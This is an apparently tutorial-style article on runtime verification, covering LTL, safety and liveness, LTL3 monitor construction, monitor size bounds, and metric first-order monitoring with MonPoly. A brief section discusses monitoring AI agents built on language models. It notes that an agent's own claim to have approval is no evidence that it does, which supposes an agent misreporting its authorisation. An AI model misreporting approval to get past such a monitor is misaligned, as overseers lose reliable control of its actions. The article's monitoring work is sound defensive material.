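# Runtime verification of temporal properties and fairness conditions for learned systems

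## How a running system is checked against a temporal property

Runtime verification checks a single run of a system against a formal statement of how the system should behave. The system may be a program, a chip or a network of sensors, and the check may happen during the run or afterwards, from a log. Most of the statements concern order and recurrence in time, such as "no data access before login" or "a reply after every request". In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) limit the discipline to detecting violations, and repairing a violation or preventing the next one is a further step that builds on detection. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues write in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the method covers few executions but can be very precise about the ones it covers.

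The logic behind most monitors comes from Pnueli (1977), who adapted a logic of tenses to reasoning about programs. In the same year, Lamport divided the correctness properties of concurrent programs into safety and liveness. These generalise two properties that Robert Floyd had proved of ordinary programs in 1967, namely that if they stop, their result is correct, and that they do stop. The name "runtime verification" goes back to a workshop founded in 2001, though other communities had long monitored running systems under other names.

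### Events, traces and monitors

Suppose a small service receives requests and sends replies. An *event* is anything an observer can record about the service. This example uses four events: *request*, *reply*, *crash*, and *idle*, which marks a clock tick when nothing else happens. A *trace* is the sequence of events that one run produces, such as idle, request, reply, idle, and so on. The service has no planned end, so the theory treats its trace as infinite. An observer sees only a finite beginning of the trace, called a *prefix*.

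Choosing which events to monitor is part of writing the specification. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that should turn red after green. If button presses also count as events and a pedestrian presses the button in between, a rule that requires red as the next event after green fails, even though the light worked correctly.

A *property* is the set of traces that count as correct. A specification is text that defines such a set, and different specifications can define the same one. English is often too ambiguous to define a single set. For example, "every request gets a reply" leaves open whether one reply may answer two requests.

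A *monitor* reads a trace one event at a time and outputs a *verdict* on the property after each event. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes the usual structure. The monitor has a set of internal states, including an initial state. One function computes the next state from the current state and the incoming event, and another assigns a verdict to each state. The rule "no reply before the first request" can be monitored with three states. The monitor starts in a waiting state, whose verdict is *inconclusive*, and stays there after an idle tick or a crash. A request moves it to a state whose verdict is *satisfied*, and a reply moves it to a state whose verdict is *violated*. Once in either of these states, it stays there. On the prefix idle, idle, request, it outputs inconclusive, inconclusive, satisfied.

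Instrumentation is the code or wiring that extracts events from the system and delivers them in order to the monitor. Bartocci and colleagues count monitors among the parts that everyone has to trust, because this kind of setup relies on few assumptions about the observed system. Engineers therefore usually generate a monitor automatically from a formula rather than writing it by hand.

### Linear temporal logic

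The formulas usually come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→). A formula is true or false at each position of an infinite trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. The table gives the four common operators, each applied to the service.

| Formula | Reading | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
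|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬crash | always: no crash now or at any later step | request, reply, then idle forever | request, crash, then idle forever |
| F reply | eventually: a reply now or at some later step | request, idle, reply, then idle forever | request, then idle forever |
| X reply | next: a reply at the very next step | request, reply, then idle forever | request, idle, reply, then idle forever |
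| (¬reply) U request | until: a request comes, and no reply precedes it | idle, request, reply, then idle forever | idle, reply, request, then idle forever |

Only X and U need definitions of their own. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines X φ as true at position *i* if φ is true at position *i* + 1. It defines φ U ψ as true at position *i* if ψ is true at some position *k* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but excluding *k*. F φ then abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

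The formula (¬reply) U request requires a request to occur eventually, so a trace can violate it either by containing a reply too early or by staying idle forever. Many ordering rules have no such requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents that run on large language models, gives the example that authentication must precede data access. An agent that never logs in and never accesses the data obeys this rule, yet its run violates (¬access) U authenticate. The better formula uses the *weak until*, which also accepts traces on which the second event never occurs and the first condition holds throughout. During the run, the two versions give the same verdicts, because they differ only on traces in which neither event ever occurs, and no prefix can show that. Their verdicts can differ once the run is over and an analyst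 evaluates the record as a complete finite trace, which is how Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan.

Operators can be nested. G(request → F reply) means that every request is followed by a reply at some later point. This settles the ambiguity in the English, though perhaps not as the service's owner would like. A trace with two requests, then one reply, then idling forever satisfies the formula, because the one reply answers both requests. Matching each reply to its own request requires events that carry identifiers. GF reply means that at every position a reply is still to come, so replies occur infinitely often.

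### Safety and liveness

In Lamport's current wording of his distinction, a safety property concerns what a program is allowed to do, and a liveness property concerns what it must eventually do. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined liveness exactly in *Defining Liveness*, starting from a definition of safety. A property is a *safety* property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. For example, G ¬crash is a safety property, and the violating prefix ends at the crash. A property is a *liveness* property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. G(request → F reply), which they call guaranteed service, is a liveness property because a reply can still come after any finite wait.

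If a property requires only that every request eventually gets a reply, engineers can make violations detectable in a finite run by adding a deadline. If a reply must arrive within three steps of each request, the prefix "request, idle, idle, idle" is already a violation. But someone has to choose the deadline, and a reply at the fourth step counts as a failure even if the delay is harmless.

Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The property (¬reply) U request is not a safety property, because a trace that is idle forever violates it even though every prefix of that trace can be continued into one that satisfies it. It is not a liveness property either, because a prefix that opens with a reply has no continuation that satisfies it. It is the conjunction of a safety property, that no reply comes before the first request, and a liveness property, that a request eventually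 comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of traces all of whose prefixes can be continued into P. S is a safety property and contains P. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside S. The traces in both S and L are exactly those of P. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside S and are therefore in L.

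A monitor can detect a violation of the S part at a specific event in the trace, but it can never detect a violation of the L part alone. The choice of split matters because Alpern and Schneider also showed that, if a system has at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. A monitor that checked those two properties separately would never detect a violation of either.

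A *co-safety* property is the counterpart of a safety property: every satisfaction shows up in some finite prefix. F reply is a co-safety property that a monitor can confirm at the first reply but can never refute. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) classifies G p as safety only, F p and p U r as co-safety only, X p as both, and GF p as neither. Monitors need the third verdict, *inconclusive*, because a finite prefix may neither confirm nor refute a property. For GF reply and G(request → F reply), the verdict is inconclusive after every prefix.

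### Model checking and testing

Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which checks whether *all* executions of a system satisfy a property. Model checking requires a model that describes every state the system can be in and every possible move between states, and a program explores this model before the system runs. Runtime verification checks only whether the one observed trace satisfies the property.

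Checking a single trace is much easier than checking every trace a system can produce. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for finite automata, the standard example. Deciding whether all of one automaton's traces are also traces of another is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether an automaton accepts one given trace takes only logarithmic memory on a nondeterministic machine. In practice, the number of states in a model also tends to grow rapidly as components are added, and a monitor never has to enumerate them.

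In a system with finitely many states, every infinite run must visit some state twice, and a second visit proves that the system could repeat the same loop forever. A model checker can therefore refute G(request → F reply) by finding a run that enters a loop containing no reply, if a request is still unanswered on entry or the loop contains a request. Leucker and Schallhart point out that a monitor cannot use this argument, because it observes only a few variables. The service may look the same at two moments even though its internal queues differ.

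A model-checking result applies to the model, and the deployed program may differ from it. A proof may also rest on unverified assumptions about the environment. Leucker and Schallhart suggest checking those assumptions at runtime and, in critical systems, monitoring even properties already proved.

Testing is closer to runtime verification. A tester picks a finite set of inputs and either compares the system's outputs with the expected ones or attaches an *oracle*, a procedure that judges the outputs and is in effect a monitor. The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Testers usually write oracles directly and try to cover enough cases with their inputs, whereas runtime verification uses whatever inputs the system receives in operation. Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor that stays in the finished product as "testing forever", and as complete in a certain sense. It is complete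 only in the narrow sense that it checks every event that happens and is visible to the monitor, but not events that could have happened and didn't.

### Online and offline monitoring

An *online* monitor works while the system runs. It has to process events incrementally, because the whole history would soon take up too much storage, and it must not slow the system much. In synchronous monitoring, the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it. Asynchronous monitoring reduces the delay by letting the system continue, but a verdict may then arrive late.

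An *offline* monitor reads a recorded trace. Overhead hardly matters, and the monitor can read the log backwards, which makes some properties easier to evaluate. However, Ferrando notes that an offline verdict comes too late to prevent any effect of the recorded execution. A tool built for online use can also process recordings, but *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) notes that an offline tool cannot always be used online.

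### Why the method suits learned components

Suppose now that the service's replies come from a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour results from training, such as an image classifier, a control policy or a language model. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows, and proving things about the trained network is hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general-purpose program verifiers, run on code that implements neural networks, solved a fair share of the problems on single layers and mathematical functions. On whole networks the share fell to single digits, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what the tools could handle. These figures do not bound what specialised network verifiers can do. But *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that proofs of network properties in general are hard to scale to production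 models and limited in the range of properties they can express.

A monitor avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the system's internals. The monitor for "no reply before the first request" has three states whether the replies come from a ten-line script or from a language model with a trillion parameters. The environment is a second reason to use a monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that physical systems with learned parts meet situations that no one can fully anticipate before deployment, while a formal proof depends on assumptions fixed at design time. A monitor checks the system's behavior in the situations that actually arise.

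A runtime monitor's verdict applies only to the execution it observes, so a run with no violations so far does not prove that the system will behave correctly later. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) acknowledges this limitation for robustness, the requirement that similar inputs receive similar outputs. The usual definitions apply this requirement even to inputs that may never occur in practice. A monitor can check only a weaker version, which applies to the current run.

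The verdict's reliability also depends on the events the monitor receives. Ferrando describes an agent that responds to computer incidents, with a monitor that requires approval before the agent applies a fix. The approval event has to come from the system that grants approval, because the language model's statement that it has approval is not evidence that it does. The resulting guarantee covers visible operations but not the model's reasoning.

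### Two senses of fairness

The word "fairness" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In the older one, a *fairness condition* requires that something requested or enabled often enough also happens often enough. Suppose the service has two clients, A and B. The formula GF request_B → GF reply_B means that if B never stops sending requests, it never stops getting replies. This rules out starvation, but a service that answers A a million times for each answer to B still satisfies it.

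*Group fairness* requires that a decision-maker's outcomes or error rates be similar across social groups. If the requests are loan applications and the replies are decisions, a fairness condition might require that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than five percentage points. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) notes that monitors built as finite automata, the usual kind for temporal properties, cannot check such statistical conditions, which need monitors that count and estimate.

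Neither the fairness condition that approvals recur for both groups nor the test of equal approval rates implies the other. A lender that keeps approving 60% of one group and 20% of the other meets the fairness condition but fails the test of equal rates. A lender that refuses everyone passes that test, since both rates are zero, but violates the fairness condition.

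## Turning a temporal formula into a monitor

The three-state monitor for "no reply before the first request" is simple enough to write by hand, but with longer formulas it is easy to miss a case. The standard procedure for generating monitors automatically, from Bauer and colleagues, takes an LTL formula and produces the smallest deterministic machine that outputs the right verdict after every prefix. The right verdict for a prefix still has to be defined, because LTL as defined so far assigns truth values only to infinite traces.

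### Three truth values

Let *u* be the prefix seen so far and φ a formula. Bauer and colleagues define the value of φ on *u*, written [*u* ⊨ φ], by considering every infinite trace that begins with *u*:

- ⊤ (true) if all of these traces satisfy φ
- ⊥ (false) if none of them does
- ? (inconclusive) if some do and some don't

LTL₃ has the same formulas as LTL and differs only in how it evaluates them on a prefix, where the verdict is satisfied (⊤), violated (⊥) or inconclusive. In the terms of *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001), which supplied the underlying idea, a prefix with value ⊤ is a *good prefix* for φ and a prefix with value ⊥ is a *bad prefix*.

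Some versions of LTL for finite traces use only true and false, and treat the trace as finished at its last event. On the prefix "request, idle", F reply is then false because no reply has come, and G ¬crash is true because no crash has come. This is reasonable for a completed record, but, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, a monitor's prefix is not a completed trace. A two-valued monitor for F reply would output "false" until the first reply and then switch to "true". An operator who saw "false" could not tell whether a property had been permanently violated or had just not been satisfied yet.

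In *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, Leucker states two requirements that distinguish the approaches. *Impartiality* forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could still lead to the opposite verdict. *Anticipation* requires a verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. No two-valued semantics can be impartial about F reply before the first reply, since both outcomes are still possible. LTL₃ meets both requirements by definition.

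Because of the third value, the verdict on a formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Bauer and colleagues noticed this, and Amjad and colleagues illustrate it with two formulas. The formula F a ∨ F ¬a requires that some step contain the event a or that some step lack it. Any first step does one or the other, so the formula is already true on the empty prefix. F b ∨ F ¬c is inconclusive there, because a trace with c at every step and no b violates it. All four parts are inconclusive on the empty prefix, so no rule for combining "? or ?" gives the correct verdict for both formulas.

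Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL₃ cannot have an inductive semantics, meaning one that builds the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. Amjad and colleagues show that this holds only if the meanings are single verdicts. They assign to each formula the set of infinite traces that satisfy it, together with all the prefixes that guarantee it. For "or", they take the union of two such sets and then add every prefix whose continuations all lie in the union. This puts the empty prefix into the set for F a ∨ F ¬a, which every trace satisfies. They checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A monitor therefore has to carry more information from step to step than the current verdicts of the subformulas, and an automaton can do this.

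### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton accepts a finite sequence if it stops in an accepting state after reading it. An infinite trace has no last state, so a *Büchi automaton* accepts one if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. Like an ordinary automaton, it has a finite set of states, some initial and some accepting, and transitions labeled with the events that allow them. For example, an automaton for GF reply needs only two states. It moves to the accepting state after every step with a reply and to the other state after every step without one.

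The word "some" in the definition matters because the automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that a state can have several possible moves for the same event, or none. Standard translations turn any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

A monitor can't run this automaton and report whether it accepts, because acceptance depends on the whole infinite run. Some nondeterministic Büchi automata also can't be made deterministic. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the example of traces over a and b that contain only a's from some point on. A nondeterministic automaton can accept these traces by changing state after the last b, but no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly this set. The construction avoids both problems by replacing the Büchi automata with automata on finite sequences before making them deterministic.

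### The construction step by step

1. **Negate the formula.** The procedure works on φ and ¬φ in parallel, because φ alone would reveal only bad prefixes. A good prefix for φ is a bad prefix for ¬φ. Negating the formula also avoids having to complement a Büchi automaton.

2. **Translate both formulas into Büchi automata.**

3. **Test each state for emptiness.** For every state, the procedure asks whether the automaton, if started there, would accept at least one infinite trace. It would if the state can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state. A standard graph search answers this for all states in time linear in the size of the automaton.

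4. **Reinterpret the results as finite automata.** The states and transitions remain the same, but the accepting states are now those that passed the test. The finite automaton for φ accepts a prefix *u* exactly when *u* has a continuation that satisfies φ. If it rejects *u*, then *u* is a bad prefix.

5. **Make both finite automata deterministic.** The usual method, the subset construction, creates one new state for each set of old states that the automaton could be in after the same events.

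6. **Combine them.** A state of the product is a pair, with one component from each deterministic automaton. The output is ⊥ if the component for φ rejects, ⊤ if the component for ¬φ rejects, and ? if both accept. They can't both reject, because any continuation satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

7. **Minimise.** A standard algorithm merges states whose outputs agree now and after every possible sequence of further events.

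The same steps work for other logics. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) applies the approach to LTrL, a temporal logic for concurrent systems.

### Example: no thread before initialisation

Bauer and colleagues take their example from C++, where a program initialises its static objects in an undefined order before its main function starts. If one of these initialisations starts a thread, the thread may use a lock that does not exist yet, a problem known as the static initialisation order fiasco. The monitor checks that no thread starts before initialisation has finished, written (¬spawn) U init. This formula has the same form as (¬reply) U request, so it should give the same three-state monitor as in the service example. A step may contain either event, both, or neither, and "idle" again stands for neither.

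The Büchi automaton for φ has two states, W (waiting) and D (done). It can stay in W on any step without spawn and can move from W to D on any step with init. Once in D, it stays there forever. Only D is accepting, because the formula requires init to occur at some point.

The automaton for ¬φ also has two states, W′ (waiting) and V (violated). It can stay in W′ on any step without init and can move to V on a step with spawn and no init. It never leaves V. Both states are accepting, because a trace on which init never occurs also violates the formula.

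All four states pass the emptiness test, because D and V accept every trace, W can reach D, and W′ accepts the trace that idles forever. All four therefore become accepting in the finite automata, and each automaton rejects a prefix only when it has no possible state left.

The subset construction is needed here because the automaton for φ can either stay in W or move to D on a step with init alone. The set of possible states then becomes {W, D}. Five pairs of sets are reachable in the product. One of them, ({W}, {W′}), outputs ?. Two output ⊤, ({W, D}, ∅) and ({D}, ∅), and two output ⊥, (∅, {W′, V}) and (∅, {V}). No later event changes a ⊤ or a ⊥, so minimisation merges the two ⊤ pairs into one state and the two ⊥ pairs into another, leaving three states. Bauer and colleagues count four product states because they treat the two automata as already deterministic, but they arrive at the same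 monitor.

The table shows the sets of possible states and the verdict after each step of three short traces.

| Trace | Possible states for φ | Possible states for ¬φ | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle, init, spawn | {W}, {W, D}, {D} | {W′}, ∅, ∅ | ?, ⊤, ⊤ |
| idle, spawn, init | {W}, ∅, ∅ | {W′}, {W′, V}, {V} | ?, ⊥, ⊥ |
| idle, idle, idle | {W}, {W}, {W} | {W′}, {W′}, {W′} | ?, ?, ? |

When init comes before spawn, the monitor outputs ⊤ at init, and threads that start later don't change the verdict. When spawn comes first, it violates the formula, and a later init cannot undo that. If the program idles forever, the verdict stays at ?, although the full trace violates the formula. The English rule doesn't cover the case where spawn and init occur in the same step. The verdict is then ⊤, because the until operator forbids spawn only at earlier steps.

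A free implementation, *LTL3 Tools*, uses this formula as its first example. It draws the resulting monitor with a green state for ⊤, a yellow one for ? and a red one for ⊥.

### Correctness and earliest detection

The correctness theorem of Bauer and colleagues covers every formula φ and every finite prefix *u*. Let *q*₀ be the monitor's initial state, δ(*q*₀, *u*) the state it reaches after reading *u*, and λ the function that assigns an output to each state. Then

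[*u* ⊨ φ] = λ(δ(*q*₀, *u*)).

The monitor always outputs the LTL₃ value of *u*. This follows from step 4. If the finite automaton for ¬φ rejects *u*, no continuation of *u* satisfies ¬φ, so every continuation satisfies φ and the value is ⊤. Likewise, if the automaton for φ rejects *u*, no continuation satisfies φ and the value is ⊥. If both automata accept *u*, some continuation satisfies φ and another violates it, so the value is ?.

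The monitor needs no separate mechanism to report a verdict as early as possible. If a trace has a bad prefix, the LTL₃ value of the shortest one is ⊥, so by the theorem the monitor outputs ⊥ at the last event of that prefix. No correct monitor could output ⊥ sooner, because one event earlier some continuation still satisfied the formula. The same holds for good prefixes and ⊤. On a trace with neither kind of prefix, the monitor outputs ? forever, as it does on every trace for GF reply.

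Other methods can be late. One family of monitors looks for *informative* prefixes, which Kupferman and Vardi describe as prefixes that tell the whole story of a violation. Bauer and colleagues compare three formulas that all mean G p:

- For G p, a step without p is informative, and the monitor reports it at once.
- For G(p ∨ X false), the violation depends on "false at the next step", which is impossible, but the prefix becomes informative only once a next step exists. The report comes one event late.
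- For G(p ∨ F false), no finite prefix is ever informative, and the report never comes.

The LTL₃ monitor is the same for all three formulas, because it depends only on which traces satisfy a formula, not on how the formula is written. This advantage may be modest in practice. Kupferman and Vardi expect formulas like the last two to be rare, since they contain redundant parts. Bauer and colleagues concede that a user may find it hard to see why an uninformative prefix is bad.

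*Formula progression* is a common alternative that builds no automaton in advance. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, ¬spawn U init stays unchanged after an idle step, becomes "true" after init, and becomes "false" after spawn alone. With G(p ∨ F false), a step without p leaves the requirement F false, which nothing can satisfy. The monitor reports the violation at that step only if its simplification rules reduce F false to "false". An earlier paper had asserted without proof that progression yields exactly the LTL₃ verdicts, and Amjad and colleagues proved this on the condition that the simplifier is powerful enough. The hard part of progression is therefore simplifying formulas rather than constructing an automaton.

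The LTL₃ monitor's verdict is also "as early as possible" only under the assumption that anything can happen next. If a model of the service shows that it never replies after a crash, a monitor for F reply could output ⊥ at a crash that comes before any reply, whereas the LTL₃ monitor's verdict would still be inconclusive. Leucker describes such a predictive monitor, which considers only continuations allowed by an over-approximation of the program, meaning a model that includes at least everything the program can do. The construction combines each Büchi automaton with the model before the emptiness test, and a fourth output signals that the observed trace doesn't fit the model. The verdicts then depend on the model being a true over-approximation, a kind of assumption that runtime verification otherwise doesn't need.

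### How large the monitor can get

Two steps of the construction can cause exponential growth. A Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, and the subset construction can then produce exponentially more states than the finite automaton had. A monitor for a formula of length *n* can therefore have up to 2^(2^O(*n*)) states. Minimisation often helps, but for some formulas even the smallest monitor is doubly exponential in *n*.

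Kupferman and Vardi proved this lower bound with a property whose good prefixes are hard to recognise. A simpler version shows the idea. Let the events be the numbers 1 to *k* and a marker &. The property requires the trace to contain a marker, and the event right after the first marker to be either another marker or a number that occurred before it. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton needs only about *k* states for this, with one group of runs for each number that might follow the marker. The prefix 1, 2, …, *k*, & is already good, because every possible next event satisfies the property. To output ⊤ at that point, a monitor must have kept track of which numbers have occurred, and there are 2^*k* possible sets.

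The full proof replaces the numbers with words of *k* bits. There are 2^*k* such words and hence 2^(2^*k*) sets of them, so *k* = 5 gives 32 words and more than four billion sets. But the LTL formula for the property grows only with the square of *k*, so the lower bound in terms of the formula's length *n* is 2^(2^Ω(√*n*)). Bauer and colleagues cite the bound with *n* in place of √*n*, which is stronger than the theorem states. The bound holds even for nondeterministic automata, because at the marker there is no next event yet that a run could have guessed.

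The difficulty comes from having to recognise every good or bad prefix, including those that are not obvious. For safety properties, Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton *tight* if it accepts all bad prefixes and *fine* if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. A fine automaton may report a violation late, but it never misses one. For the safety formulas they consider natural, building a fine automaton is no harder than building the Büchi automaton for the formula, which avoids the second exponential step. They left open whether this is feasible for every safety formula.

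Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential step without giving up early verdicts. Their implementation builds the two finite automata of step 4 but does not make them deterministic. While the system runs, the monitor stores the set of states that each automaton could currently be in and updates both sets after every event, as in the table above. It outputs ⊥ when the set for φ contains no accepting state, and ⊤ when the set for ¬φ contains none. If a finite automaton has *N* states, its deterministic version can have 2^*N*, but storing the current set takes only *N* bits. Each event takes longer to process, however, because the monitor must follow the transitions of every state in the set. The first exponential step remains, because the emptiness test requires the complete Büchi automata before monitoring begins.

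The worst case seems to be rare in practice. In the journal version of their paper, Bauer and colleagues applied the construction to the LTL formulas in a well-known collection of real specifications. Almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

### When a monitor can be smaller than an automaton for the property

A monitor can need fewer states than an automaton that accepts the same property, because it has to separate only prefixes whose verdicts differ now or later, rather than all satisfying traces from all violating ones. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) studies this difference. In one of its examples, over the events a, b, c and d, a trace is correct if it contains no d and has either a c or infinitely many a's. The smallest deterministic automaton that both accepts this property and works as a monitor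 has four states. But before the first d, the verdict is always inconclusive, because a later d would violate the property and an endless run of a's would satisfy it. After a d, the property is permanently violated, so a monitor needs only two states to output exactly the LTL₃ verdicts.

Diekert and colleagues' best-known example allows a far larger saving, but the smaller monitor does not check how a trace begins. The events are a and b, and a trace is correct if it begins with exactly *n* a's, for some fixed *n*, followed by a b and an a, and never contains two b's in a row. This is a safety property, and any deterministic Büchi automaton that accepts it needs more than *n* states because it has to count the a's at the start. They observe that a monitor that only waits for two b's in a row needs just three states. The first means that the last event was not a b, the second means that it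 was, and the third outputs ⊥. If *n* is a thousand, the monitor has over three hundred times fewer states than the automaton, and this ratio grows without limit as *n* grows.

This works because Diekert and colleagues define a monitor more loosely than Bauer and colleagues do. Its verdicts must be correct, and some verdict must remain reachable from every state, but it doesn't have to give every verdict that the prefix justifies. Diekert and colleagues note that the three-state monitor does not react after *n* + 1 a's, although the property is already violated. If the trace consists of a's forever, the monitor never reports the violation, so it isn't even "fine" in Kupferman and Vardi's sense. The monitor that reports every bad prefix immediately has *n* + 4 states, one more than it takes to track the opening and the b's that follow. The three-state monitor checks only the rule against two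 b's in a row, which agrees with the claim of Bauer and colleagues that any machine smaller than their minimal monitor must either be nondeterministic or check a different property.

Whether the small monitor is good enough depends on which violations matter. It is a sensible choice if a wrong opening is harmless and two b's in a row are dangerous, though that could be written into the formula directly. Diekert and colleagues warn against minimising a monitor without regard to what it misses. In their extreme example, the property requires texts to use printable characters, and the texts are encoded in 7-bit ASCII, which also has 33 non-printable characters. A monitor that reports a violation only when one particular non-printable character appears satisfies their definition and is very small, but it would miss even basic syntax errors.

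## Monitors for time, data and numbers

In LTL an event is a plain label such as *request* or *reply*. LTL formulas can specify the order of these labels, but they cannot express a 24-hour deadline, because they measure time in steps and the number of steps in a day varies. They also cannot require that an approval and a later payment concern the same account. An engineer could write one formula per account if the list of accounts were fixed, but new accounts may open while the system runs. LTL has no arithmetic, so it cannot express a cap on the total a customer withdraws in a month.

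Many monitors for such requirements evaluate the formula directly instead of first building an automaton. The method is simplest for formulas about the past.

### Past-time formulas

*Once p* means that p holds now or held at some earlier event. *p since q* means that q holds now or held at some earlier event, and that p has held at every event after it. The rule "no reply before the first request" can be written as reply → once request, which the monitor checks at every event. Whether this formula holds at an event depends only on the events up to that point, so the monitor can give a definite verdict immediately. Requiring such a formula to hold at every event is a safety property, and the first failure completes a bad prefix.

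Each operator has a recurrence that computes its value now from its value one step ago:

- once p now = p now, or once p one step ago
- (p since q) now = q now, or both p now and (p since q) one step ago

Before the first event, both values count as false. Suppose a crash wipes out the service's pending requests, so a reply is allowed only if a request has arrived since the last crash. The rule is then reply → (¬crash since request). The table evaluates both rules on a trace of six events.

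| Step | Event | once request | ¬crash since request | reply → once request | reply → (¬crash since request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | request | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | reply | true | true | true | true |
| 4 | crash | true | false | true | true |
| 5 | reply | true | false | true | **false** |
| 6 | request | true | true | true | true |

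The crash at step 4 resets the "since" value, so the reply at step 5 violates the second rule but not the first. For either rule, the monitor needs to carry only one bit from step to step. *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*, by Basin, Bhatt and colleagues, describes Havelund and Roşu's general algorithm, which stores the truth values of all subformulas at the two latest events. Its memory therefore grows linearly with the length of the formula and does not depend on the length of the trace. An explicit automaton might need a separate state for every combination of these truth values.

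### Time windows

*Metric temporal logic* attaches time intervals to the operators, and every event has a timestamp. If timestamps are in hours, once[0,24] p means that p holds now or held at some event in the last 24 hours. Several events in a row may have the same timestamp, so the term *time-point* refers to a position in the trace, not the clock time.

The recurrence still works if the interval shrinks by the time that has passed. Let *d* be the time since the previous event. Then

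once[0,*b*] p now = p now, or both *d* ≤ *b* and once[0,*b* − *d*] p one step ago.

Suppose an approval arrives at hour 0 and other events follow at hours 20 and 30. At hour 20, once[0,24] approval depends on once[0,4] approval at hour 0, which is true. At hour 30, it depends on once[0,14] approval at hour 20, which is false because the approval came 20 hours earlier, outside the 14-hour window.

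The length of the next gap isn't known in advance, so the monitor stores one bit for each possible remaining window, from [0,0] to [0,24]. This takes 25 bits, or 86,401 if timestamps count seconds. Thati and Roşu introduced this technique, and Basin and colleagues point out that it depends on whole-number timestamps, since otherwise there would be infinitely many remaining windows. For this formula, the monitor can instead store only the time of the latest approval.

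### Rules about data

*Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) adds parameters to events and lets formulas quantify over them. Consider the rule that every irreversible action on an object needs an approval for that object within the last 24 hours. If the objects are accounts and the irreversible action is a payment, the rule is

G ∀x (pay(x) → once[0,24h] approve(x)).

The variable x ties the payment to an approval for the same account. MonPoly, a tool from ETH Zurich, checks rules of this kind. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that the tool drops the outer "always" and "for all" from the rule and negates the rest, which here gives pay(x) ∧ ¬once[0,24h] approve(x). At each time-point, MonPoly outputs the values of x that satisfy this formula, so it reports which account lacked an approval.

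MonPoly evaluates the formula's innermost parts first and stores the intermediate results as finite tables, much as a database does. One table holds the accounts in the current payments, and another holds recent approvals with their times.

| Hour | Events | Approvals stored | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | A at 0 | none |
| 10 | approve(B) | A at 0, B at 10 | none |
| 20 | pay(A) | A at 0, B at 10 | none |
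| 30 | pay(A), pay(B) | B at 10 | A |
| 34 | pay(B) | B at 10 | none |
| 35 | pay(B) | empty | B |

At every time-point, the monitor deletes approvals older than 24 hours, then adds new ones. It then removes from the payment table every account that also appears in the approval table, and any account that remains is a violation. A's approval has expired by hour 30. B's is exactly 24 hours old at hour 34 and still counts, because the interval includes its endpoint. The rule lets one approval cover any number of payments within the window. An owner who wants a fresh approval for each payment has to add a payment identifier to both the payment and approval events.

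MonPoly can also compute sums, counts and averages over a window. Basin and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. In their log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which also adds up to more than $10,000, but no 30-day window contains both withdrawals. MFOTL works with sets, in which identical entries merge, so the formula must record the time-point of each withdrawal to keep Alice's two from counting as one. Two equal withdrawals by the same user at the same time-point would still merge.

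### Formulas that MonPoly rejects

MonPoly's tables must all be finite, so it rejects formulas that could have infinitely many answers. For example, ¬approve(x) is true of the infinitely many possible account names without a current approval. MonPoly accepts the same negation in the payment rule because pay(x) restricts x to the accounts in the current payments.

Basin and colleagues give a less obvious case, the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. Negating it directly gives publish(r) ∧ ¬eventually[0,6] approve(m, r). If nobody approves a report, the formula is true for that report with every possible m, so the answer is again infinite. Writing "there is no m who approves r" instead leaves only the report in the answer. MonPoly also rejects "eventually" without an upper time limit, since it would have to wait forever to establish a violation.

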